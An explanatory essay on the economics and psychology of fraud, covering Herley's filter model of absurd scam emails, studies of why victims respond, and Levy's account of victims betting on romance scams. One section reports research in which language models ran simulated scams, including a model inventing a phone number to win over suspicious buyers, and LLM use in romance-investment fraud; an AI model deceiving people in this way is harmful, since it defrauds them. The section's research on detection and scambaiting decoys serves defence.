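Suppose some workers produce 50,000 dollars' worth of output and others 100,000, and employers can't tell them apart. Employers pay 100,000 to anyone with a diploma and 50,000 to anyone without one. The diploma teaches nothing useful, but the effort of getting it is as bad as losing 75,000 dollars for a less productive worker and 37,500 for a more productive one. A less productive worker would come out only 25,000 ahead with a diploma, compared with 50,000 without one, so he doesn't get one. A more productive worker comes out 62,500 ahead with a diploma, so he gets one. Employers can therefore tell the two groups apart by who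 has a diploma.

The signal stops working if it becomes too cheap. If the diploma cost the less productive workers under 50,000, they would all get one too. Signaling can also be wasteful. If the two groups were the same size and nobody had a diploma, employers would pay everyone the average of 75,000, which is more than even the more productive workers have left after paying for their diplomas.

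A signal helps the recipient when it costs a false source more than a true one, as a warranty or an agreement to be paid only for results does. The bank letter in the earlier example was such a signal. Expense alone is not enough, because a swindler with many victims may find it easier to rent a grand office than an honest inventor does.

### The fraudster's filter

Many fraudsters send emails that almost nobody believes. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, suggested that the absurdity is useful to the fraudster. He found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects such frauds named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country.

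Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes time. A fraudster loses that time whenever he pursues someone who eventually backs out. He therefore has to classify people, and he can make two kinds of mistake: pursuing someone who will never pay, or ignoring someone who would have. Herley writes his expected profit as

(d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N.

N is the number of people, and d is the share of them who would pay if pursued. G is the scammer's net gain from each person who pays, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't. The true-positive rate, tp, is the share of potential victims the scammer pursues, and the false-positive rate, fp, is the share of everyone else he pursues. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). For example, if one person in a hundred would pay, the net gain from each victim has to be more than 99 times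 the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't pay.

In Herley's main example, the gain is nine times the cost, and the fraudster can tell a random potential victim from a random other person 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, he does best by pursuing 81.8% of the potential victims, which means also pursuing 18.2% of the others. If only one in a hundred would pay, he does best by pursuing just 34% of the potential victims and 1.3% of the others.

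The table applies these rates to a million people, of whom 10,000 would pay. Each victim pays 100 dollars and each conversation costs the fraudster 10, so G is 90.

| Policy | Victims | Others pursued | Profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue everyone | 10,000 | 990,000 | −9,000,000 |
| Loose filter | 8,180 | 180,180 | −1,065,600 |
| Strict filter | 3,400 | 12,870 | +177,300 |

The strict filter gives up 4,780 people who would have paid, but it is the only one of these policies that makes money. Herley argues that the wording of the first email does this filtering. People who have heard of the fraud, look it up, or ask a sensible relative don't reply to a story about a Nigerian fortune. A more believable story would bring in more victims, but also far more people who waste the fraudster's time and then back out.

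A fraudster with little money has to be even more selective about whom he targets. Suppose each attempt costs 20 dollars, one in a thousand succeeds, and the gain from a success is large enough to make attempts profitable on average. A fraudster who starts with 10,000 dollars has about a 60% chance of spending it all before he finds his first victim.

### Filter or habit?

Herley's numbers show only that an absurd email could be more profitable than a believable one. The anthropologist Radu Umbres points out in *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* (Cognition and Culture) that Herley counted the emails sent but had no data on which ones succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian emails and earn almost nothing, while a few fraudsters with better stories make most of the money.

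Umbres suggests that the format survives because it is easy to copy. The first people to succeed with it were probably Nigerians, and their friends and relatives imitated them. A Nigerian fraudster can also produce local documents, or find an accomplice to play a government minister, more easily than if he claimed to be Romanian. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) likewise notes that fraudsters reuse a story that has worked, with small changes, because this is easier than inventing a new one.

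The two explanations are compatible. If fraudsters copy whatever seems to make money, they could end up with an effective filter that nobody designed. Umbres proposes checking whether many fraudsters from elsewhere pretend to be Nigerian, since they would be giving up the local advantages. A more direct test would compare the profit from absurd and believable emails, after accounting for the time spent on people who back out. Without such data, Herley's explanation is plausible but unproven.

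Another critic, in flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls the argument a tautology, like saying that worms catch the fish that bite worms. This seems unfair, because Herley makes a falsifiable claim that a more believable email would catch more victims but earn less.

### When replies cost almost nothing

Herley's argument depends on replies being expensive, but language models can now write them. If a conversation in the example above cost 1 dollar instead of 10, the loose filter would earn about 630,000 dollars and the strict one about 324,000. The fraudster would then earn more by telling a more believable story, and would more than double his number of victims. People who recognise fraud by its absurdity would miss more of it.

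Early evidence came from targeted phishing emails. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found that automated emails succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 54.2% for a human expert's. The expert needed 30 minutes for each email, and the automated system needed one minute. The researchers warned that the large profits this implied might last only until people adapted.

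In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested complete conversations by instructing ten language models to offer free garden furniture on an online marketplace and get the buyer to pay a delivery fee, either 70 dollars in advance or 35 in advance and the rest on delivery. Language models also played the buyers. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. This is weak evidence of how often people would pay, since the buyers were prompted to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation.

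The cost of the conversations is more informative. All 1,200 cost about 18 dollars, or 1.5 cents each, including the buyers' side. At that price, the fraudster in the example would earn about 985,000 dollars by pursuing everyone, more than with either filter. In Squire's own fraud, talking to everyone would cover the cost of the conversations if about one buyer in 2,300 sent 35 dollars. She left out the cost of marketplace accounts and of moving the money, which could easily be larger than the cost of the conversations.

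The most suspicious buyers wanted proof that they could find the seller again, such as a phone number. Kimi, a Chinese model, invented a number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time. The buyers treated the number as something a fraudster would find hard to provide, but anyone could make one up. Three other models usually agreed to let these buyers pay on delivery, which a real fraudster could not do profitably.

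Frauds that take weeks are harder to automate. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, all from operations that court people online and then steer them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early, mostly scripted work of finding targets and winning their trust. These workers dropped anyone who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, much as Herley's model predicts.

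All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. They said cost was still the main obstacle to automating more, because trafficked workers cost less than the models. Squire's figures from a year later suggest that cost is becoming less of an obstacle, although her typical successful chat took three turns, whereas a courtship takes weeks. Senior specialists still handled the final stage, when victims hand over large sums. If automation produces more trusting victims than these specialists have time for, the specialists will still need to choose among them.

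Automation may also increase the number of people worth pursuing. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a person and with a language model posing as one. At the end, 46% installed an app the model recommended, and 18% installed one the person recommended. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced fraudsters might have done better. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than sending money.

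Automated replies can also help people fight fraud. Herley suggested wasting fraudsters' time with fake victims, and language models can now play that part in large numbers. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between automated fraudsters and automated decoys. A fraudster who mistakes a decoy for a victim loses little time, but he may reveal the bank account he uses to collect money, which investigators can then report. In the simulations, fraud became unprofitable once decoys made up a large enough share of fraudsters' contacts, though the threshold depends on the model's assumptions.

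Fraudsters therefore have a reason to filter even when conversation is almost free. But an absurd story would not keep decoys away, because they can pretend to believe anything. A fraudster who fears decoys has to look for signs of a real victim during the conversation, before he says where to send the money.

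## What in a fraudulent offer makes people respond?

Psychologists have interviewed victims, counted the words in fraudulent letters and posted imitation letters to the public to try to find out why some people reply.

### From the first letter to the last payment

Much of the evidence comes from *The psychology of scams* (2009), which University of Exeter psychologists wrote for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. In the advance-fee frauds it describes, the fraudster poses as someone like a senior official or a dead politician's lawyer. He asks to use the recipient's bank account to move 10 to 20 million dollars abroad, and offers 25 or 30 per cent of the money in return. If the recipient replies, the fraudster sends forged bank statements as proof that the money exists. He then empties the account using the details the recipient has given him, or persuades the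 recipient to send some cash up front. He often asks for secrecy, which keeps away anyone who might recognise the fraud.

In a prize fraud, the recipient gets a letter announcing that he has won. To collect the prize, he has to pay a processing fee, order something from a catalogue or ring an expensive phone number. Sometimes the small print reveals that he has only a tiny chance in a draw he could have entered for free. Victims of fake foreign lotteries often pay several fees, because the fraudsters keep giving new reasons for not releasing the winnings.

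Wood, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Call to Claim your Prize* that many letters ask only for a phone call or an email address, which is a smaller request than a fee. Someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. A call also gives the fraudster a chance to persuade the victim directly. Fraudsters also buy and sell lists of people who have responded.

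### What victims remembered

The Exeter researchers interviewed 30 people and analysed the accounts of the 25 who had lost money. These people had fallen for fake lotteries, prize draws, work-from-home schemes and racing tipsters, among others, but none had fallen for the classic advance-fee letter.

Many had trusted the offer because it looked official or professional. One mentioned the quality of the paper. Another had checked the company's website at the fraudsters' suggestion and found that it matched what they had said on the phone. But a dishonest company can put up a website almost as easily as an honest one, so the match is very weak evidence that the offer is genuine.

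The size of the prize also made the fee look trivial. One man sent £12 to claim about £5,800, although he told the interviewer he knew he wouldn't get it. At those amounts, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is better than about one in 480. Others had imagined what they would do with the money, such as helping a disabled son. The researchers call this preoccupation with the prize "phantom fixation".

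Deadlines stopped some people from making enquiries. "If I'd taken time, I would've thought myself out of it," one of them said. Others felt committed after months of friendly phone calls, or paid again because they had already paid once. Several had told nobody about the offer, and one woman kept quiet because her husband would probably have called her a fool. The researchers suspected that people who kept an offer secret half knew they were making a mistake.

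People gave these explanations of their own mistakes after they had learned about the fraud. It may be easier to blame a convincing letterhead than to admit wanting the money badly. The interviews also had no comparison group of people who had considered and refused the same offers.

### What the letters contained

The researchers then used software to count words in 583 fraudulent letters, emails and web pages, and sorted the common words by the kind of persuasion they seemed to serve. Words about the size of the prize, words that suggested authority or security, and words that suggested scarcity, such as a deadline, each appeared in about 97% of the documents. Words that prompted a small first step appeared in 98%, and emotional words in 93%.

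These are much the same things that victims had mentioned, which might mean that fraudsters have learned what works. The researchers also suggest that people susceptible to other methods may not become victims until fraudsters use those methods, or that some people may be susceptible to almost any method and mention only the ones they have encountered.

Some of the words are there for practical reasons, since a fraudster has to explain how to send the money. The researchers also had no matching count for honest advertisements, many of which mention deadlines and prizes too, so a recipient can't use the counts to judge how strong a warning sign a deadline is.

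The sweepstake letters were covered in seals, coats of arms, barcodes and phrases like "Privileged Privacy Rights Contract Document". The researchers thought people familiar with real official letters would probably find these suspicious. That would fit Herley's idea of a filter, though fraudsters may just have been copying one another.

### Comparing victims with other people

For the third study, the researchers collected 103 usable questionnaires from a panel of volunteers and 116 from households in two towns in Somerset. Each group included only about a dozen victims and a smaller number of people who had nearly responded to a fraud. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about a fraudulent offer they had received.

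Victims and near-victims agreed more than other people with almost every kind of statement. Among the volunteers, whether someone was a victim, a near-victim or neither accounted for 46% of the variation in answers about trust and authority, compared with 28% for scarcity, 27% for positive emotions and 12% for the effort people had put into understanding the offer. The Office of Fair Trading report concludes that no single weakness distinguished victims better than the others. Trust had the largest figure in both groups, but this could be chance because there were so few victims.

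A more basic problem with the comparison is that victims were describing an offer they had accepted, while most of the others were describing one they had ignored. Someone who has paid a company will naturally remember it as having seemed trustworthy. The answers may therefore reflect how people see an offer they accept more than any lasting difference between victims and everyone else.

The same problem affects the surprising result that victims reported more effort than non-victims. Many non-victims presumably threw the letter away after a glance, which takes little effort. The result does count against the idea that victims pay without thinking, but it doesn't mean that people would be safer if they read less carefully.

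### Ten thousand imitation prize letters

In the fourth study, an experiment, the researchers posted 10,000 imitation prize-draw letters, half to a general mailing list and half to people who had reportedly taken part in postal lotteries. The eight versions of the letter offered a very large or a moderate prize, with or without official symbols, and with or without wording meant to make readers imagine having the money.

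Half of the recipients first saw a letter explaining that this was research. The other half first saw the prize letter and found the explanation only if they were interested enough to open it. Nobody had to send money. The researchers asked everyone to complete a questionnaire about their reactions and received 422 usable replies from the first group and 525 from the second.

When people knew from the start that the letter was part of a study, a larger prize raised their average intention to respond from 1.06 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of this increase came from people who had responded to a fraud before. When the letter looked real, the size of the prize had no overall effect.

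The researchers concluded that people who think about such offers in the abstract expect a big prize to tempt them, but that other features matter more when a letter actually arrives. Alternatively, a larger prize may have been more attractive but less believable, so that the two effects cancelled out. The researchers analysed the two mailings separately, and could easily have missed an effect in the second as small as the one in the first. The experiment is therefore better evidence that prize size has a small effect than that the effect disappears when a letter looks real.

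Official symbols and emotional wording affected each other in the letters that looked real. The table gives the average intention to respond.

| Type of letter | Everyone | People who had responded to a fraud before |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.53 | 3.59 |
| Plain, with emotional wording | 1.74 | 2.58 |
| Official | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| Official, with emotional wording | 1.51 | 3.58 |

Emotional wording made a clear difference only when the letter also looked official. Among people who had never responded to a fraud, official symbols lowered the average intention to respond from 1.34 to 0.84. This fits poorly with the theory that people respond because they obey authority, although the symbols may have reminded readers of other frauds. The right-hand column is based on only about 84 people, so the differences within it may be due to chance.

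The largest difference by far was between people who had responded to a fraud before and those who had not. When the letter looked real, the first group averaged 3.00 and the second 1.09. The gap was about as large in the openly labelled mailing.

In *Why do individuals respond to fraudulent scam communications and lose money?*, a journal article based on this research, Fischer, Lea and Evans (2013) concluded that people who had complied with frauds differed from others mainly in their response to very large rewards, their excitement at the thought of winning, their reliance on signs of authority and their self-confidence. The results of the mailing that looked real give little support to the first of these differences, because even past responders showed no clear preference for the larger prize.

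Even this mailing did not fully test how people behave. About nine in ten recipients sent nothing back, and those who replied already knew the truth when they filled in the questionnaire, so they were recalling how they had felt when they first read the letter.

### Perceived benefits, risks and fees

Wood and colleagues tested the effects of authority and scarcity by changing single phrases in a prize letter. They based the letter on 25 real ones that had attracted victims, and recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To test authority, they had some participants read that their details came from Target, Costco and Walmart, while others read that the details came from "our vendor". To test scarcity, they gave a firm deadline in some letters and only urged the reader to claim the prize soon in others.

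Of the 211 participants, 48.8% said they were at least somewhat likely to contact the "activation number". The researchers had expected 5 to 10%. Neither the shops nor the deadline made a detectable difference (p = 0.22), and the four versions of the letter accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

Changing one phrase is a weak test, however. *Consumers' response to mass market scam solicitations* compared whole letters. It sorted 215 real ones into four types, such as colourful letters with many prizes and emotional letters that stressed urgency and kept mentioning the prize. It then assigned 281 people to read one type each, and their intention to send money depended on the type. The overall style of a letter may therefore affect people's responses even if the name of a shop does not.

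Participants' opinions of the offer predicted their answers much better than its wording did. In the first experiment by Wood and colleagues, ratings of the benefits accounted for 41% of the variation in willingness to call, and ratings of the risks for 28%. But participants gave these ratings just after saying whether they would call, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their answer. People would also be expected to accept an offer more readily when they see large benefits and small risks in it, and it is harder to explain why they see it that way.

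In a second experiment, 291 people read a letter that asked for no activation fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. The fees made people less willing to respond, but 25.7% were still willing. Because the researchers varied the fee, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the ratings. In the University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams*, Wood suggests that before replying to such a letter, people should ask themselves whether they would pay a fee. That seems sensible, because real fraudsters often mention the fee only after the victim has called.

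The 48.8% figure does not mean that half the public would call a fraudster, because these people had agreed to read the letter for 50 cents, whereas many recipients of a real one throw it away unopened. As Wood explains in The Conversation's *Why are there so many suckers?*, they also knew they were taking part in an experiment, and saying "likely" had no consequences for them. Some people who say they would call never would, and some who do call would hang up when they heard about the fee. An intention to call can't show how many people would pay, or whether the features of an offer that attract callers also persuade them to send money.

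### Offers during the pandemic

For *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* (2021), Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues showed five messages to 210 American adults in June 2020. Four were fraudulent: an email supposedly from the World Health Organization, a text message about exposure to the virus, an advertisement for colloidal silver and an announcement of a vaccine said to cure the disease in hours. The fifth was a genuine advertisement for face masks.

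On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average willingness to act was 1.73 for the fraudulent offers and 2.44 for the genuine offer of masks. Their average ratings for genuineness were 2.51 and 4.17. So they could tell the difference on average, but they were reluctant to act on the genuine offer too. A campaign that only made people more suspicious might have put some of them off buying masks.

People were more willing to act on the messages if they saw larger benefits in them, found them more genuine or perceived less risk. The standardised coefficients were 0.74 for benefits, 0.67 for genuineness and −0.59 for risk, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship. When the researchers included all their measures in one model, the coefficients shrank to 0.34, 0.18 and −0.21. Nolte (2020) had found similar links in a study of a sweepstakes letter.

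The main analysis averaged responses to all five messages, including the real one, so someone who wanted to buy a face mask counted as slightly more susceptible to fraud. The results show more about what makes people open to offers in general than about why they fail to recognise false ones.

Another predictor in the combined model, with a coefficient of 0.28, was "positive urgency", a tendency to act rashly when in a good mood. Nolte and colleagues concluded that susceptibility is a problem of impulse control, but this seems too strong, because several other measures of impulsiveness in the survey predicted little or nothing once the model included the other predictors. More educated participants were slightly more willing to respond in this survey, but slightly less willing in the prize-letter experiment by Wood and colleagues. Education may have different effects on different kinds of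 offer, or these small differences may not be reliable.

### Advertisements that are too good to be true

In *Fraudulent Advertising Susceptibility* (2015), McAlvanah, Anderson and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tried to separate doubts about a claim from doubts about a whole type of product. They created two versions of an advertisement for each of four products: a diet, a home-based job, a holiday and a drink. One version of the diet advertisement guaranteed weight loss of up to two pounds a day, while the other promoted food that keeps people feeling full for longer.

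Each of the 254 participants, mostly students at George Mason University, rated two implausible advertisements, two plausible versions and four ordinary advertisements for things like pizza. On average, they rated the credibility of the implausible claims at 2.4 out of 7, the plausible versions at 4.4 and the ordinary advertisements at 5.1. So people were reacting to the claims themselves as well as to the kind of product. But about 12% of the ratings for implausible advertisements were above the middle of the scale. Almost half of these were for the "free" holiday, perhaps because companies do sometimes give trips away.

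How much people believed the ordinary advertisements was almost uncorrelated with how much they believed the implausible ones (the correlation was 0.035). General distrust of advertising didn't help people discount the implausible ones, but selective distrust did, such as distrust of unknown companies or of offers that demanded an urgent response. Each extra point on a scale of this selective scepticism was associated with a credibility rating about 0.53 lower. In signal detection terms, the selectively sceptical people seem to have had better sensitivity, not just a stricter criterion.

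Knowledge about consumer matters helped a little, lowering the rating by about 0.15 for each question, out of four, that a participant answered correctly. People who overestimated how well they had done compared with others found the implausible advertisements more credible.

The economists had also expected careful thinkers to be harder to fool. They tested this with three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants who solved more of the puzzles found the implausible advertisements more credible, as did those who correctly answered a difficult question about expected value. As one explanation, the economists suggest that reflective people talk themselves out of a correct first impression.

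These findings support only tentative conclusions. The result for the puzzles came mainly from the holiday advertisement, and the one for expected value was significantly stronger among graduate students than among undergraduates. The participants were also unusually good with numbers, with 51% in the highest category of numerical skill, compared with 7% of American adults. Finding an advertisement credible also doesn't mean that someone will buy the product.

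### Are victims greedy or careless?

Some victims blame their own greed, and one Exeter interviewee used that word. Others said they were desperate or wanted the money for their family. Many frauds don't promise a fortune. Some work-from-home schemes offered 6 to 8 pounds a page, and some advance-fee letters ask the recipient to rescue an orphan.

Larger prizes made no clear difference in the mailing that looked real, although they should have attracted many more people if greed were the main cause. McAlvanah and colleagues found no reliable link between believing the implausible advertisements and being impatient or willing to take risks. People who see large benefits in fraudulent offers are more willing to respond to them, but the same is presumably true of genuine offers, so wanting a benefit can't by itself explain why someone accepts a false one.

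Carelessness may explain some responses, since deadlines stopped some victims from checking and some people act rashly when excited. But victims reported putting more effort into assessing offers than non-victims did, and one prize-draw victim read his letter repeatedly, looking for a catch in the wording. Several interviewees, such as investors who had dealt with genuine stockbrokers, knew a lot about the subject of the fraud. McAlvanah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than the general public, while victims of lottery fraud knew less. Knowledge may make people overconfident, as the Exeter researchers believe, but investors are also more likely to receive investment offers and be interested in them.

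Some of this effort went into evidence that the fraudster had supplied. The man who kept rereading his letter could confirm that it promised him 5,800 pounds, but not that anyone intended to pay. The website and phone call that the investor compared came from the same people. Both might have learned more from talking for a few minutes with someone unconnected to the offer, which is one reason fraudsters ask for secrecy.

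## Do victims believe the promise, or bet on it?

Some victims in the Office of Fair Trading's study said they were taking a long shot, including a man who sent £12 for a prize he didn't expect to get. A £12 gamble is easier to understand than why people send thousands of pounds to someone whose story they doubt, because people usually check a claim more carefully when they have a lot to lose.

### How people check what they hear

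*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental processes for guarding against false information from other people. This vigilance is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. The paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to walk into them but still pay some attention to where others are going, and more if someone behaves oddly.

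People judge both a claim and the person making it. A good informant has to know the truth and be willing to share it, just as the source of an offer has to be able and willing to deliver. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind. But adults, including trained ones, are bad at detecting lies from a person's manner. A fraudster with a calm voice can therefore seem trustworthy, but the absurdity of his story should still give him away.

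Some psychologists think people are more gullible than this. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe a statement automatically and reject it only later. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers used statements that would matter more if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic belief.

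Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, told the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that people are more vigilant about beliefs that have consequences for them. He thinks they more often trust too little than too much. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, he argues that most popular false beliefs have little effect on what people do. Some people who report such beliefs don't hold them. For example, a 2020 survey suggested that 4% of Americans were drinking or gargling household cleaners to ward off COVID-19. Later researchers found that almost everyone who gave this answer was an unreliable respondent, including some who also said they had died of a heart attack.

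Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias?*, tested whether higher stakes make people more careful. In their first experiment, 72 people listened to two invented reports of armed robberies. A man and a woman read the reports, one reading the true statements and the other the false ones, and participants knew which speaker to disbelieve. The false statements made one robber seem worse and the other seem better. Participants who received only a flat payment still gave harsher judgments of the robber made to seem worse, by an average of 0.74 points across four scales. Participants promised an extra 5 euros per report for a fair sentence judged the two robbers about equally.

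In a second experiment, with 284 people online, the money helped only if people knew about it while they were listening. Raising the stakes afterwards did not undo the effect of the false statements. This could matter for fraud, because many fraudsters tell their story first and ask for money later. Someone who chats with a stranger for a month has little at stake until the stranger asks for money, and by then may have absorbed much of what the stranger said. But a victim has far longer to reconsider than someone who has just heard a two-minute recording.

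### Doubting a letter and answering it anyway

Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, showed 701 American adults a letter that promised a $500,000 prize to anyone who called an "activation number". Although 75% identified the letter as a scam, 43% said they would consider calling. Only 25% thought it was genuine, so at least 18% would consider calling even though they had identified the letter as a scam.

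Even the 18% may be too high because of the order of the questions. Soon after reading the letter, participants said whether they would call. They then answered questions about their own experience of fraud before judging whether the letter was genuine. Some may have believed the letter when they said they would call, and become suspicious only when they were asked about fraud.

The best predictor of willingness to call was how large the benefits seemed, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74 on its own and 0.52 in a model with all the measures. Thinking the letter genuine had a coefficient of 0.48 on its own but only 0.05 in the full model, which could easily be due to chance. Ratings of benefits probably partly reflect belief, because someone who thinks a prize is fake has good reason to rate its benefits as small. The results therefore don't show that people respond to the prize whether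 or not they believe in it.

A more obvious objection is that a phone call takes little time. If that time is worth a dollar, the call is worth making whenever the chance of getting the $500,000 is better than one in 500,000. Someone who was 99.9% sure that the letter was a scam could still sensibly call, at least if the call carried no other risk. Because the letter asked for no fee, this experiment shows that people will consider a small bet on something they doubt, but not that they will stake thousands on it.

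### Eve and the soldier

In *Betting on Scams* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy tries to explain the expensive cases. He sets aside frauds that would convince almost anyone, such as a fake email from a solicitor during a house purchase. He accepts Herley's suggestion that an absurd story can filter for unusually credulous people, but thinks there are far more fraudsters than such people could support. He gives no figures for either group.

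His main example is Eve, whose story comes from a book on romance fraud by Becky Holmes. Eve's marriage had broken down, her friends lived far away and poor health had forced her to give up her job. On a dating app she met "Michael", who said he was a soldier and soon told her the UN had posted him to South Sudan. He sent her a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to ship them to England for the two of them.

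Eve didn't send the £5,000, but she repeatedly sent smaller amounts. When Michael asked for £2,000 to travel to her, she sent £1,200 in two instalments. He then claimed to be stranded at Tel Aviv airport without his passport or money, and she told him she had nothing left to send. Finally, supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 for his life. Eve went to the police, and she realised he was a fraud only after they ran his photographs through a reverse image search.

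Levy thinks this story was too implausible for Eve to have fully believed it, and suggests that she bet on it. People often bet on things they don't expect to happen. For example, 44% of Britons said they had played the lottery in the year to 2020. Part of the attraction is that winning seems close, since only the numbers drawn would have to be different. Mercier similarly thinks that amateurs who lose their savings by trading shares are mostly gambling, and that nobody had to persuade them to do it.

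But hardly anyone spends thousands of pounds on lottery tickets, so Levy needs another reason why victims pay so much. He argues that it is more rewarding to imagine something that may already be true than something that might happen later. A roulette player is uncertain only about where the ball will land. Eve did not know whether Michael was real, so she could imagine that a man who loved her was already trying to reach her and that she was no longer lonely.

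On this account, paying also keeps the fantasy going. It stops Michael from leaving and is a sign to Eve herself that she believes in him, which makes it easier to keep imagining that he is real. Levy adds that a larger payment is a stronger sign, so the pleasure of imagining always offsets some of the cost.

In the notation used earlier, a recipient who cares only about the outcome pays when pB is greater than c. Levy in effect adds a reward, r, which the victim receives straight away whether or not the story is true. She then pays when

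pB + r > c.

Suppose a life with Michael would be worth £50,000 to Eve, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that he is genuine. That chance is worth £500, which is less than the £1,200 she sent. But if a few more weeks of imagining that he is on his way are worth another £800 to her, she gets £1,300 of value from the payment, £100 more than she sent.

### Could she simply have been unsure?

A simpler explanation leaves out r. Perhaps Eve thought Michael might be genuine, which philosophers call having partial credence in a claim, and the chance seemed worth the money. Levy rejects this explanation because he thinks people act on whatever they consider most likely when the stakes are high and they are paying attention.

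This seems wrong as a general rule. Homeowners pay for fire insurance every year without expecting a fire, and investors put large sums into young companies that will probably fail. The probability only has to exceed the break-even point, c/B. With the invented numbers, that is 1,200 divided by 50,000, or 2.4%. Eve could have been 90% sure that Michael was a fraud and still have expected to gain by paying. Bostrom's Pascal reasoned the same way when he handed over his wallet.

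Michael's odds were very long, and Levy could reply that people don't stake large sums at such odds, but Eve may not have thought they were so long. Levy judges her doubts mainly by how absurd the story looks to outsiders, and he quotes none from Eve herself. Her actions suggest she took Michael fairly seriously. She reported his kidnapping to the police, which makes sense only if she thought he might exist. She also refused the largest requests and paid some of the smaller ones, as someone moderately unsure might, although she may just have been short of money.

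A fraud may also look less absurd to someone who hears the story bit by bit. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who had been defrauded or lived with someone who had. One woman, who had paid a caller claiming to be treating her missing cat, said that the answers to her questions "were slowly getting rid of any doubt I had". Her fraudster's story was much more believable than Michael's, so Levy would not find her case puzzling. But it shows that doubts can shrink during a fraud, whereas someone who reads the whole story afterwards sees all the warning signs at once.

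Partial credence does less to explain why victims don't check. If Eve thought there was a 10% chance that Michael was real, she should have expected a reliable check to save her £1,080 (90% of £1,200), and a reverse image search is free. But someone who is paying partly for a fantasy has a reason not to search, because the result might end it. The failure to check is therefore better evidence for Levy's account than the size of the payments, though still not strong evidence, because Eve may not have known that she could search for a photograph.

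Levy's objection to partial credence therefore fails, but his idea about fantasy may still be right. His account itself needs partial credence, because he accepts that a victim certain of the fraud would walk away. It is still unclear how large r is. If victims' estimates of p are fairly high, they would pay even if r were close to zero.

### Lapses and half-beliefs

Vigilance may also simply fail sometimes. Levy thinks this helps explain why Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist, gave $50,000 in cash to a stranger. According to ABC7 New York's *Charlotte Cowles says she was convinced to hand over the large sum*, the first caller claimed to be from Amazon and said someone had compromised her account. Another then claimed to be from the Federal Trade Commission and told her she was a victim of identity theft. The calls lasted about five hours.

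Cowles told one caller that she doubted he was a CIA agent. But she recalls in *The Day I Put $50,000 in a Shoe Box* that he knew her address and Social Security number, and that her two-year-old son was playing in the living room. He also said someone was watching her home. By the time she handed over the money, she was exhausted and frightened, and the callers had warned her not to tell anyone.

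Romance frauds last for weeks or months, so the victim has many chances to think again, at least after each night's sleep. Levy concludes that a momentary lapse of judgement can't explain them. This is a good argument against momentary lapses, but some causes of bad judgement persist, such as Eve's daily loneliness. If Pantazi and colleagues' results carry over to fraud, a story she absorbed before Michael asked for money could also have kept influencing her afterwards.

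Philosophers have also proposed several states that fall short of full belief. One is "alief", an automatic reaction that conflicts with what a person believes, as when someone on a glass floor feels afraid despite knowing it is safe. Others are beliefs that guide a person only in some situations, and states between believing and not believing. Levy argues that such states mostly affect how people do things rather than what they decide to do. An alief might make Eve's heart race when Michael writes, but it is harder to see how it could make her arrange a bank transfer. He thinks half-beliefs may have had more influence on Cowles, who was too tired and scared to think clearly.

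Cowles also had no pleasant fantasy to protect, since she would have been delighted to learn that the whole story was false. Levy suggests that she may have bet on one part of it, that the callers were real officials who could help her. Partial credence fits her case more easily. She had good reason to think that criminals might have her personal details, and she may have thought that refusing to cooperate would put more than $50,000 at risk. Fear of a loss can make paying seem worthwhile, just as hope of a gain can, so one explanation could cover both women.

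### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Levy proposes a test with two groups of gamblers. In the first, a partner known to lie a certain proportion of the time tells each gambler that she has already won and that the money is in her kitty, which she can't yet see. The second group bets on the turn of a card with the same chance of winning. Levy predicts that people will stake more when they may already have won. If only the probability and the size of the prize matter, the two groups should stake the same amount.

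Levy presents this as a proposal and reports no results. When he wrote, he knew of no direct experimental evidence for it. As possible indirect evidence, he mentions the success of the company Publishers Clearing House with letters telling people they "may already be a winner". It is hard to tell how much the wording helped without knowing how many people would have answered a letter saying they might win later.

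Only one group in this test has to rely on a possible liar, which complicates the comparison. People who hate being lied to might stake less on the partner's word even if Levy is right about fantasy. A third group could bet on a card that the dealer has already turned over but kept hidden. Comparing their bets with bets on a future card would show whether it matters that the result already exists, without involving a possible liar. Even then, a few dollars in a hidden kitty are a poor substitute for the companionship that Michael offered.

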